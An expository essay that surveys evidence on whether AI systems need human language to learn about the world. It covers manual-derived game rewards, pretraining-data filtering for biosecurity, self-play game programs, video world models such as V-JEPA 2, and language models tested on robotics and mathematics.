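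Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, observed that the best programs of the time beat people at most Atari games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. People learn the games much more quickly. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021) attributes people's speed partly to what adults already know about objects and physics, and adds that verbal instruction makes them faster still. A person who plays without a manual still has that prior knowledge, so comparing people with and without a manual measures only what the manual adds.

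Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, found a way to give a program some of that information. Their system turns a manual into extra rewards:

1. A language model extracts answers from the manual to questions such as "What is the objective of the game?" and "What happens when the player hits a ghost?"
2. Another language model reads those answers and decides whether the player should hit a ghost in order to win.
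3. While the game is running, the system adds 5 points to the learner's reward whenever it touches something that the language model approved of, and subtracts 5 when it touches something the model advised against.

The learner itself never reads anything; it uses ordinary reinforcement learning with a more informative reward. To make the games harder, the researchers withheld the real score until the end, so a program without the manual had no immediate sign that ghosts were bad. They tried the method with four existing learning programs. The table gives the score without the manual first, then the score with it.

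| Learning program | Tennis | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

The manual helped in every case here. The averages over repeated runs show the same result, except for one Breakout score of −4.5 with the manual, which is probably a misprint because Breakout has no negative scores. A few lines from Wikipedia worked as well as the official manual, which suggests that the learners needed very little information. The researchers also gave the system the positions of objects in these three games, read directly from the simulator's memory, so it didn't have to find them on the screen.

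When the programs received the usual score throughout the game, the manual still sped up training but no longer improved their final results. With the manual, Agent57 needed 600,000 steps of Tennis, 510,000 of Ms. Pac-Man and 8,911 of Breakout (a 112-fold speed-up) to reach the level it normally reached after a million. The paper is inconsistent about whether these runs used the usual score or the delayed one. Language was also replaceable in this method, because the learner received the manual's advice as a short list of objects marked +5 or −5, which a programmer who had played the game could have typed in.

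### Taking text out of training

All these experiments add a small amount of text to a task. The opposite approach is to remove text from a language model's huge training set and see what the model fails to learn without it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld text about a hazardous area of biology from language models, hoping to make them safer to release. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as much text in total as an unfiltered model.

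The researchers then tested the models' knowledge of the subject. A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the original version of their test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did worse than an ordinary model. On a harder version, where a model had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on other academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension did not decline overall.

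The filtered models kept much of their ignorance even after further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about the removed subject. Despite lacking this knowledge, they could still read and use a document about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. This was an easy reading test, though, since any nonexpert could have found the answers in the summaries.

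The researchers also wrote deliberately false texts about the subject and trained models on them, expecting this to reduce what the models knew. Scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better. As with the scrambled Civilization manual, text can raise a score for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true, or even readable.

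A much larger model lost less ability when material was withheld from its training. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent. The failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent.

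This wasn't a clean test of withholding text, so it doesn't show that a model hardly needs to read about hacking to become good at it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot also removed some of the reinforcement learning environments where the model would have practiced hacking, so part of the loss may come from missing practice. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so the released model may have kept what K3 had already learned about cyberattacks.

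Still, it isn't surprising that the biology models lost more. Someone who understands programs well can often work out how to break one, and can check by trying. It is hard to work out from general biology which mutations appeared in a particular virus in a particular experiment, and a model without a laboratory can't check. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, which makes them easier to remove than general tendencies such as rudeness.

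### Why necessity needs a different kind of evidence

These experiments support the efficiency claim for learners that can use the text, at least on tasks where most of what they need fits on a page or two. The size of the benefit is harder to generalize because most of the tasks are games that people designed, with short rules that are nearly always accurate when written down. No equally short set of rules exists for running a hospital or finding a new antibiotic.

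Most of the comparisons also leave out the training needed to learn to read. Advice saved the model in *Language and Experience* a median of 1.25 attempts per game, but the model could use the advice only because Meta had already trained LLaMA on a vast amount of text. If that training were equivalent to a million attempts, the model would have to play 800,000 games before the advice made up for it. The training also serves many other purposes, though, so it would be unfair to count all of it against ten video games. The Civilization comparison does include some of the learning, because the program learned everything except the grammar while playing with its manual. It still won far more often than the versions without a manual when all of them had the same computing time.

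These experiments can't establish the necessity claim, even where the learner without text fails. If that learner succeeds within *B* attempts, the task doesn't require text, but if it fails, the experiment has shown only that this learner needs more than *B* attempts, and a different learner might have needed only ten. For example, Colas and colleagues tested their own model and a standard reinforcement-learning program without advice, giving each the same ten lives. Their model solved all ten games, while the standard program failed to complete a single level of any of them. Someone who had tested only the standard program might have wrongly concluded that these games are impossible to learn so quickly without being told the rules.

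The learner had an advantage because the researchers had given it a list of the kinds of rules that such games can have, so it already knew that some objects kill and others can be pushed. This was a lot of human help, but none of it was text that the learner had to read. An agent that relied on LLaMA to choose its moves could read the advice but hardly benefited from it, and it rarely got past the first level with or without advice. In these games, the ability to use evidence mattered more than the ability to read.

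Removing text from training has a different weakness as a test of necessity. The filtered biology models had no cameras, instruments or test tubes, so text was their only source of knowledge about the world. Any learner that loses part of its only source will lose whatever it could have learned only from that part. To test whether text is necessary, researchers would have to replace it with another source, such as a laboratory, and give the learner enough time to use it.

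The strongest argument that language is necessary rests on things like contract clauses that nobody has invoked. Games can't test this argument, because every rule that affects a player's score eventually shows up in play, where a patient enough player can find it by trial and error.

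## AI systems trained without human language

Researchers have trained some programs to play games and others to learn about physical objects from video, all without text, speech or captions. But people can put knowledge into a system without using words, by programming the rules, deciding what earns a reward, or choosing what the system watches. The more help of this kind a system had, the less its success counts against the claim that an AI must learn language to understand the world.

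### Board games

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most likely. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way. The network's weights start out random, so the first games make little sense. Training then moves its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results, which improves later searches.

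DeepMind supplied the rules but no human games. The search needs the rules to compute which position follows from each move, and the rules also define winning, which is the reward.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by imitating human players. Huang and Lin write that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, skipped this stage and raised the Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player should win only about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind had also improved the algorithm. AlphaGo Master, which combined nearly the same new algorithm with human games, had a rating of about 4,860, and AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. So the program did better without human games, but leaving them out explains only the smaller part of the gain.

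MuZero (2019) planned without being given the rules. It learned a model that predicted the reward, the best next moves and the likely result for any imagined sequence of moves. In real games, software still listed the legal moves and determined the winner.

These programs are also relevant to McCarthy's doubt that a program like Samuel's could ever discover "the opposition" in checkers. King and pawn endings in chess depend on a principle of the same name. A program that plays these endings at a superhuman level must be able to apply the principle, whether or not it has anything like a concept of it.

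Computers can practice board games unusually quickly, though. In its longest training run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Playing that many games on one physical board, at an hour each, would take about 3,300 years. A language-free system running experiments in a chemistry laboratory would gain experience at a pace much closer to that of the physical board.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

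In the video game Minecraft, players gather materials from a landscape of blocks and combine them into tools. To get a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and so on back to gathering wood by hand. Earlier programs needed recordings of expert players or a sequence of lessons that researchers designed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) described DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds without either. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

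DreamerV3 trains three neural networks together while it plays. A world model compresses each screen image into a short code, then predicts the next code and reward from what has happened so far and the action taken. A critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. An actor chooses the actions and learns entirely from sequences that the world model predicts.

Those imagined sequences are only 16 steps long, so the critic has to account for everything after that. It estimates the total

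*R* = *r*₀ + 0.997*r*₁ + 0.997²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₙ is the reward *n* steps ahead. A reward 230 steps away therefore counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts about 5 percent. Minecraft updates 20 times a second, so 1,000 steps take less than a minute. A diamond ten minutes away would count for less than a quadrillionth of its value. If the diamond were the only reward, a new player would have almost nothing to guide it.

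The researchers avoided this problem by also rewarding items on the way to the diamond, such as the iron pickaxe. These rewards were still sparse, and DreamerV3 had to discover how to make each item. But by rewarding the right items, people gave it an outline of the recipe as numbers, much as Wu and colleagues' system turned a game manual into rewards. People also designed Minecraft's world, so DreamerV3 learned their rules for iron and very little about real iron.

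Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots. In Minecraft, it found diamonds reliably, while the other algorithms they tried got no further than the iron pickaxe. Larger versions also needed less practice, which matters for any learner that practices in the real world.

A successor, Dreamer 4, returned to using human help. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) explains that it learned from recorded play and that, during testing, a sequence of prompts guided it through the intermediate tasks. Learning from recordings suits robots, which can break things while they practice, but someone has to make the recordings.

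### A million hours of video

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a system could learn about the real world mainly by watching. They trained a network with about a billion weights on over a million hours of internet video and a million still images. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that co-author LeCun proposed in 2022.

The training hides patches of a video and has the network fill them in, but it doesn't have to reproduce the missing pixels. An encoder *E* turns the visible part *x* into a set of numbers, and a predictor *P* uses them to guess the numbers that a second encoder *E*′ gives for the complete video *y*. The training program tries to minimize the difference

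|*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)|.

This lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, and concentrate on things like the path of a moving object. But the network could also reduce the difference to zero without learning anything, if both encoders gave every video the same numbers. To prevent this, the researchers make *E*′ a slowly changing average of earlier versions of *E*, and they don't let the training program adjust *E*′ directly to reduce the difference.

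Watching doesn't show a system what its own actions will do, so the researchers added a second stage. They froze the encoder and trained another network on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. This network learned to predict the next frame's numbers from the current frame and a proposed movement. To have the robot move a cup, researchers give it a photograph of the cup in its new place. The robot uses the network to predict the results of possible movements, chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the photograph, moves a little, and looks again.

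The method worked on robot arms in two laboratories, with objects the system had never seen. The researchers had collected no data from those robots and gave the system no reward. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to handle everyday objects without reading or hearing about them.

People still shaped much of the training, mainly by choosing the video. The researchers filtered the largest collection by keeping scenes that resembled four existing collections of human activities, such as cooking. This raised average scores on recognition tests by 1.4 percentage points compared with unfiltered video. They also set by hand how often training drew on each source. One source of 168 hours, about 0.01 percent of the video before filtering, supplied 5.6 percent of the training samples. Another source consisted of YouTube tutorials, in which people had filmed what they thought a learner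 should see. The videos probably also included some written language, since signs and captions are common in internet videos, although nothing in the training singled them out.

| System | Rules | Reward or goal | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Supplied | Winning | Its own games |
| MuZero | Enforced by the game, not given to the planner | Winning, or the game's score | Its own games |
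| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Not supplied | Rewards for items on the way to a diamond | Its own play |
| V-JEPA 2 | Not supplied | A photograph of the desired result | Video that people filmed, filtered and weighted, then robot recordings |

None of these systems has general knowledge of the world, so they don't disprove the claim that such knowledge requires language. But they do show that a machine can form useful abstractions and plan ahead without language, which people sometimes deny.

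### What video models don't show

Some video models can generate a convincing clip of a cup falling off a table. *Visual General Intelligence*, an August 2026 white paper by Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, collects ten views on what machines could learn by seeing. In one of them, Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu argue that such a clip proves only that the model has learned what falling cups look like. The model might contain nothing that corresponds to mass or friction. The difference becomes apparent when someone asks about the effect of an intervention, such as tilting the table. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits had a similar weakness, since it predicted positions well without having learned the gravitational force.

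Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind is more optimistic, because generating video is so demanding. A network that only labels photographs can answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, but one that generates the whole scene must also get the cow and its shadow right. Geirhos points to Google's video model Veo 3, which can find the edges of objects and solve simple mazes although nobody trained it for either task. This is some evidence that prediction produces general skills, but weaker evidence about learning without language, because Veo 3 generates videos from written descriptions and its training used captions.

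Another contributor, Zhuang Liu, explains why learning from video may take so much computing. A sentence can summarize what happened in a room using symbols that people have already worked out. A video of the room has no such units. Pixels are too small to mean anything, and the learner has to discover which details matter. Liu guesses that some kinds of visual intelligence may need 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computing as language training does. Nobody has measured this, but if Liu is roughly right, the efficiency claim holds even for a system that learns mainly from sight, for a reason similar to Lupyan and colleagues' point about inherited categories.

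Not everything is easier to learn from words, though. Wu and Wu point out that much of how the physical world behaves has never been written down, such as how a particular stroller folds or how dough gives way under a rolling pin, but a camera can record both.

Systems like V-JEPA 2 also can't answer questions on their own. To test it on questions about videos, Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and trained the two to work together. The combination scored 84.0 percent on PerceptionTest, a leading result at the time for models with about eight billion weights. It scored much lower on some other tests, including 40.3 percent on TOMATO, which covers the order and direction of events. The work suggests that a vision system can work well with a language model even if its own training didn't include language, which many researchers had thought was necessary.

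It is hard to say how much of such a score comes from the video. If a clip shows someone cracking eggs into a bowl and the question is what they are making, the language model could contribute a lot from its training on text about baking. Kataoka and colleagues make the same point about vision-language systems in general. The robot experiments are better evidence of what V-JEPA 2 learned without language, because its planner chose the movements without a language model.

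### The case for experience

In their essay, Silver and Sutton argue that the next large gains will come from data that an agent generates by acting. The human record doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet, and any fixed dataset stops being useful once the agent outgrows it. The agent's own attempts produce harder and more informative data as it improves.

Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards. If an expert scores an AI system's proposals before anyone tries them, the system can't learn to make good proposals that the expert underrates. Kahn's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators took for a mistake but which proved key to winning the game. A human rater would probably have marked it down. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure what happens, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength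 of a new material. People can still supply these rewards, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good, rather than predicting that from the recipe.

The argument about rewards is strong, and it applies to any system that learns from people's approval. The essay's claim about timing has held up less well. In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". But a 2026 article on the news site Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, found little hard evidence that larger models would stop improving any time soon, even though it was otherwise sympathetic to the alternatives. A model first trained on text can also learn from its own attempts later, through reinforcement learning.

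AlphaProof, one of the essay's main examples, is a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. DeepMind also used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical writing into formal notation. AlphaProof shows how far a system can go beyond human examples by learning from experience, but it provides little evidence about whether a system could start without them.

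Silver and Sutton acknowledge that older game-playing systems never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, and that human data gave language models the breadth those systems lacked. They want to combine that breadth with the ability to discover things, not to start without human data. In a footnote they add that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. By the same reasoning, reading a book counts as experience for an AI agent.

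They are more radical about reasoning, and consider it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for it. They expect a system to find better ones by learning how to think from experience. If they are right, a machine might learn most of its facts from text and still do most of its thinking in some other form.

### Would a flat-Earth model stay one?

Silver argues against relying on text by imagining a model trained on the writings of people who all believed that the Earth was flat. Its answers would continue to reflect that belief. In the essay's longer version, a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each stage to the next by testing their ideas against the world. According to the essay, a model that can't do this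 will become an "echo chamber" of what people already think.

This is right as a description of imitation. If every author in the library writes that the Earth is flat, the network is penalized least for predicting "flat".

A reader can sometimes learn something from a text that its author rejected, because people write down observations that don't fit their beliefs. The Greek historian Herodotus reports that Phoenician sailors went around Africa and claimed that the sun was on their right as they sailed west around its southern end. Herodotus didn't believe this claim, but the sailors should have seen the sun there, because south of the tropics the midday sun is in the north.

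Travelers' notes could settle the flat-Earth question in the same way. At noon on midsummer's day, the sun is almost directly overhead at Syene in southern Egypt. In Alexandria, about 800 kilometers north, it is 7.2 degrees from overhead. The Greek scholar Eratosthenes assumed that the Earth was round and the sun very far away. On those assumptions, the Earth's circumference is 800 × 360/7.2 = 40,000 kilometers. But a flat Earth also fits both measurements if the sun is only 800/tan 7.2° ≈ 6,300 kilometers up. A third measurement 4,400 kilometers north of Syene, about as far as central Norway, would show which is right. The sun there should be 40 degrees from overhead if the Earth is round and 35 degrees if it is flat.

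If the library contains all three measurements, a model that can do trigonometry could work out that the Earth is round, even if the traveler in Norway believed it was flat. Training the model only to predict text may not lead it to do the calculation, but training it to find explanations that fit the most observations might, even without a camera.

If nobody has measured the angle in Norway, someone has to go there and measure it. The history of general relativity includes both a case where the necessary measurements were already published and one where they still had to be made. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with figures that had been in print since 1859, but testing his prediction about starlight required new observations during the eclipse of 1919.

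The argument also applies to experience. A system that learned only from a camera in a Kansas field would have good evidence that the Earth is flat. To find out otherwise, it would have to travel a long way or hear from someone who had. Silver's example is a good reason to let a machine check what it reads, but it gives little reason to keep the machine from reading.

### The companies

According to its investors, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further than the essay and excludes human language altogether. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver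 puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The company's news so far has been about funding, computing and hiring, and includes no research results by which to judge the approach.

Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games, because StarCraft allows so many possible actions that random play almost never finds a good strategy. The real world allows far more, so the team will presumably have to solve this problem another way if it wants to do without human examples.

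What the system can learn depends largely on where it gets its experience. Huang and Lin write that it will learn in "a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, the people who build it will put what they know into it, as Minecraft's designers did. A system can't discover a law of chemistry in a simulation that leaves out chemistry. If the system has to learn in the real world, it can't gain experience as quickly as AlphaGo Zero, which played 29 million games against itself in 40 days.

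Sutton has raised a version of this problem himself. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they put forward the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's approximations will therefore always be incomplete, so it has to keep updating them. Current networks are bad at this because training them on something new tends to damage what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says it is "totally curable" with a method called continual backpropagation. The lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. It will take a working system to show whether the method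 prevents forgetting at that size.

Oak Lab gives language a smaller role but does not clearly exclude it. Its founders want agents to learn from their own experience "rather than from us", but Sutton also says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. An agent that never stops learning could encounter text at any point, as a person does.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, also keeps language but gives it a smaller role. According to Transformer, one part of its planned system will take in sights, sounds and words and compress them into an abstract description, while another part acts and learns from the consequences. LeCun objects to making text prediction the foundation. The company hopes that its world models will eventually handle abstract causes and effects too, such as the steps in launching a product in a new market. The best support for the plan is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun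 helped to develop before he left Meta, but the tasks it has handled, such as moving a cup, are far simpler than launching a product.

Most contributors to the white paper also want to keep some role for language. Kataoka and colleagues state that visual general intelligence "is not a rejection of language". Yuki Asano, who comes closest to the position of Ineffable's investors, wants a system that learns from a continuous stream of visual experience, without labels or captions, and compares it to a baby with no goal and no speech. The system would discover that objects persist and that containers hold things, and only afterward learn words for them. People could then use language to ask it questions, set it goals and occasionally correct it. Asano's proposal reverses the order claim but still gives language an important role.

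Yilun Du thinks that watching isn't enough, and cites a classic experiment by Held and Hein with pairs of kittens. Both kittens in a pair saw nearly the same things, but only the one whose own movements controlled what it saw learned to guide its behavior normally by sight. Although kittens differ from neural networks, Du's point seems to hold for V-JEPA 2 too. The model learned a lot from video alone, but it could plan movements only after a second stage of training, on records of a robot's movements.

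David Fouhey, who works with astronomers and biologists, describes limits that more video won't overcome, such as the impossibility of going back to 1970 to collect more birds. When a vision model produces a new measurement of the Sun, there is often no correct answer to compare it with, so scientists check it against equations and readings from other instruments. They also have to know each instrument's faults, because models learn false signals as readily as real ones. Solar data, for example, have contained false signals that repeat every 24 hours. This checking currently relies on experts, who learned much of what they know from other people's papers.

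Wu and Wu describe the most direct evidence of how much today's systems still rely on language. Language models can now write programs that describe physical objects, including where a door's hinge is and how far the door opens. They can run the program, compare the result with a picture, and correct their mistakes. But they rely heavily on what they have already learned about everyday objects and on concepts people have given them, and they do worse as researchers take that help away. Wu and Wu think the most important question is whether a system could work out such concepts from what it observes.

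## What the strongest language-trained systems show

The systems trained without language can play games and move cups. The most general AI systems of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, write software, answer legal questions and prove theorems, and their developers started by training them on text. Text training is clearly one way to begin building a system with broad knowledge, but it may not be the only way. Similarly, nearly every airliner burns kerosene, but that is poor evidence that no other fuel would work.

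### A robot, a puzzle and a proof

These systems can do some tasks that are very unlike writing prose. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of nine language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practiced in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

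The models can mostly work out what to do but fail at the hand movements needed to do it. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found a similar split in a different set of 42 tasks. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks like arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialized robot models had the opposite strengths.

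Whole jobs are even harder. According to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*, a November 2026 test, Robots' Last Exam, gave nine models 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five using free-floating grippers and a movable camera, but no model completed any when it had to control a robot's body.

Language models do better on abstract puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI system learns to handle unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own supporting software and used, on average, about half as many actions per level as people did. It scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software.

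Language models have produced mathematical proofs that no one had written before. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* says they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been unsolved for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal notation.

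Nobody had written those nine solutions down, so the system can't have copied them. This counts against the idea that a model trained on text can only repeat what people already think. David Silver could fairly reply that Lean gave the system a way to test its attempts, which is a kind of experience. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to learning from text, because a proof follows from a short list of axioms, whereas physics may require measurements.

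### A head start for trial and error

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao argued in a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, that text training finally made reinforcement learning work on a wide range of tasks. BestHub's *Why Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* summarizes the recipe as massive-scale language training, enough data and computing power, and reasoning treated as an action. A reasoning step doesn't affect the outside world, but it can change what the system does next. Yao's earlier slides, *Language Agents*, describe the older approach, in which an agent learns by trial and error alone, needs millions of rounds of training, and then generalizes poorly.

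The abacus task shows how this might work. Suppose the abacus has three rods, so it can show any number from 0 to 999. It starts at 127, the robot has to add 215, and the only reward comes when the beads show 342. A learner with no concept of number might as well choose a setting at random, which gives it one chance in 1,000 of being right. If it also manages to move the beads to its chosen setting only one time in ten, it will earn a reward about once in 10,000 attempts. With five practice attempts, its chance of earning any reward is about 0.05 percent. Even a lucky success would teach it little, since the next scene has different numbers and one reward doesn't reveal that the task is addition.

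A language model can read the instruction, add the numbers and work out where each bead belongs before the robot moves. If it is just as clumsy, each attempt has one chance in ten, and its chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Its failures are also more useful. It knows which bead it meant to move, so it can see from the camera that the hand stopped short and write a note to push further next time. (The real test gives partial credit, which would help a beginner too.)

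Researchers have found this kind of benefit in practice. In an experiment described in Hugging Face's *Language models in RL*, a language model practiced in a text-based world. What it had already learned helped it adapt quickly, and after practicing it also handled new tasks better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest which actions are worth trying, so that a learner wastes less time on the others.

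Those suggestions can also get in the way. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, point out that a language model's knowledge is fixed, while the learner has to deal with how one particular environment responds. If the learner always follows the model's advice, it explores too little to find out. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) raises a deeper objection, arguing that developers should use rewards from the beginning. In its experiments, language models struggled to solve simple problems, such as sorting a list, in obscure programming languages, though they could easily solve such problems in Python or Java. OpenAI's o1, which had practiced reasoning through reinforcement learning, did best but still struggled. That was a fair criticism of the models of 2024. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles suggest that the weakness has shrunk a great deal,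 though they don't show whether text or later practice caused the improvement.

Yao gives a good argument that language makes learning more efficient. But the abacus calculation depends on what the learner already knows, not on where it learned it. A system without language that had learned to count by handling pebbles would have much of the same head start, if it could find out that the task was to add.

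### What else went into these systems

It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to text. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that systems people still call language models now also take other kinds of input. The humanoid's only view of the room came from its camera, so a model that had never learned from images could hardly have done the test. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning and on computer code, which is text but not human language.

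In the robot test, a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced. Engineers usually train such controllers by trial and error in simulation, without any text. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. So text training probably explains the melody the robot played on the piano, but not its ability to stay upright.

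The failures are just as hard to interpret. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median attempt took 16.6 minutes. With better software, the same model succeeded every time and took 4 minutes.

Text also had a large practical advantage. People had already written a great deal of it and put it on the internet, whereas recording an hour of a robot's movements requires running the robot for an hour. Once text training worked, it attracted far more money than any language-free system has had. Even the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised came only in 2026. Part of language models' lead may therefore come from higher spending. But investors funded larger language models because smaller ones had already given good results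 for the money, which is roughly what the efficiency claim predicts.

### A fairer comparison

Lupyan and colleagues propose a direct test that would remove many of these complications by comparing networks trained with and without language. Researchers could train two copies of one network on the same video with the same amount of computing, after removing all speech and writing from one copy's video. They would then test both on tasks without words, such as choosing the shape that completes an analogy, or predicting where a woman will look for her keys after someone has moved them while she wasn't looking. If language isn't necessary, the network trained without it should be able to match the other one, but Lupyan and colleagues expect it to struggle with such tasks and with learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

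A gap in the scores would support the efficiency claim but wouldn't show that language is necessary, since more video or a better design might close it. The soundtrack is also extra data, so a careful experiment would give the second network other data to compensate, such as distance measurements.

Lupyan and colleagues cite narrower comparisons, in which adding language to the training of image networks made the networks' visual representations much more like people's. Language had a real effect, but these comparisons measure resemblance to people rather than ability. A machine could categorize what it sees quite differently from us and still predict it better than we do.

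### General relativity from a 1911 library

Another test would measure how far a text-trained system can go beyond what it has read. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

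A 1911 library already held much of what Einstein used. It had special relativity, his observation that gravity feels just like acceleration, the mathematics of curved spaces, and the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. It also had the numbers needed to check an answer. General relativity implies that Mercury's orbit turns on each circuit by an extra

6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians,

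where *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of the orbit. That is about 0.1035 arcseconds, and Mercury goes around 415 times a century, which gives the missing 43. A model that produced this formula from its own theory would have done much more than say something suggestive about curved space. Starlight is a trickier check, because Einstein published a prediction in 1911 that was about half the correct value. A model that gave that figure might just be repeating it.

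NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that the Einstein test is a test for superintelligence rather than for human-level AI, since hardly any human could pass it. That makes the test more relevant to what a superintelligence needs.

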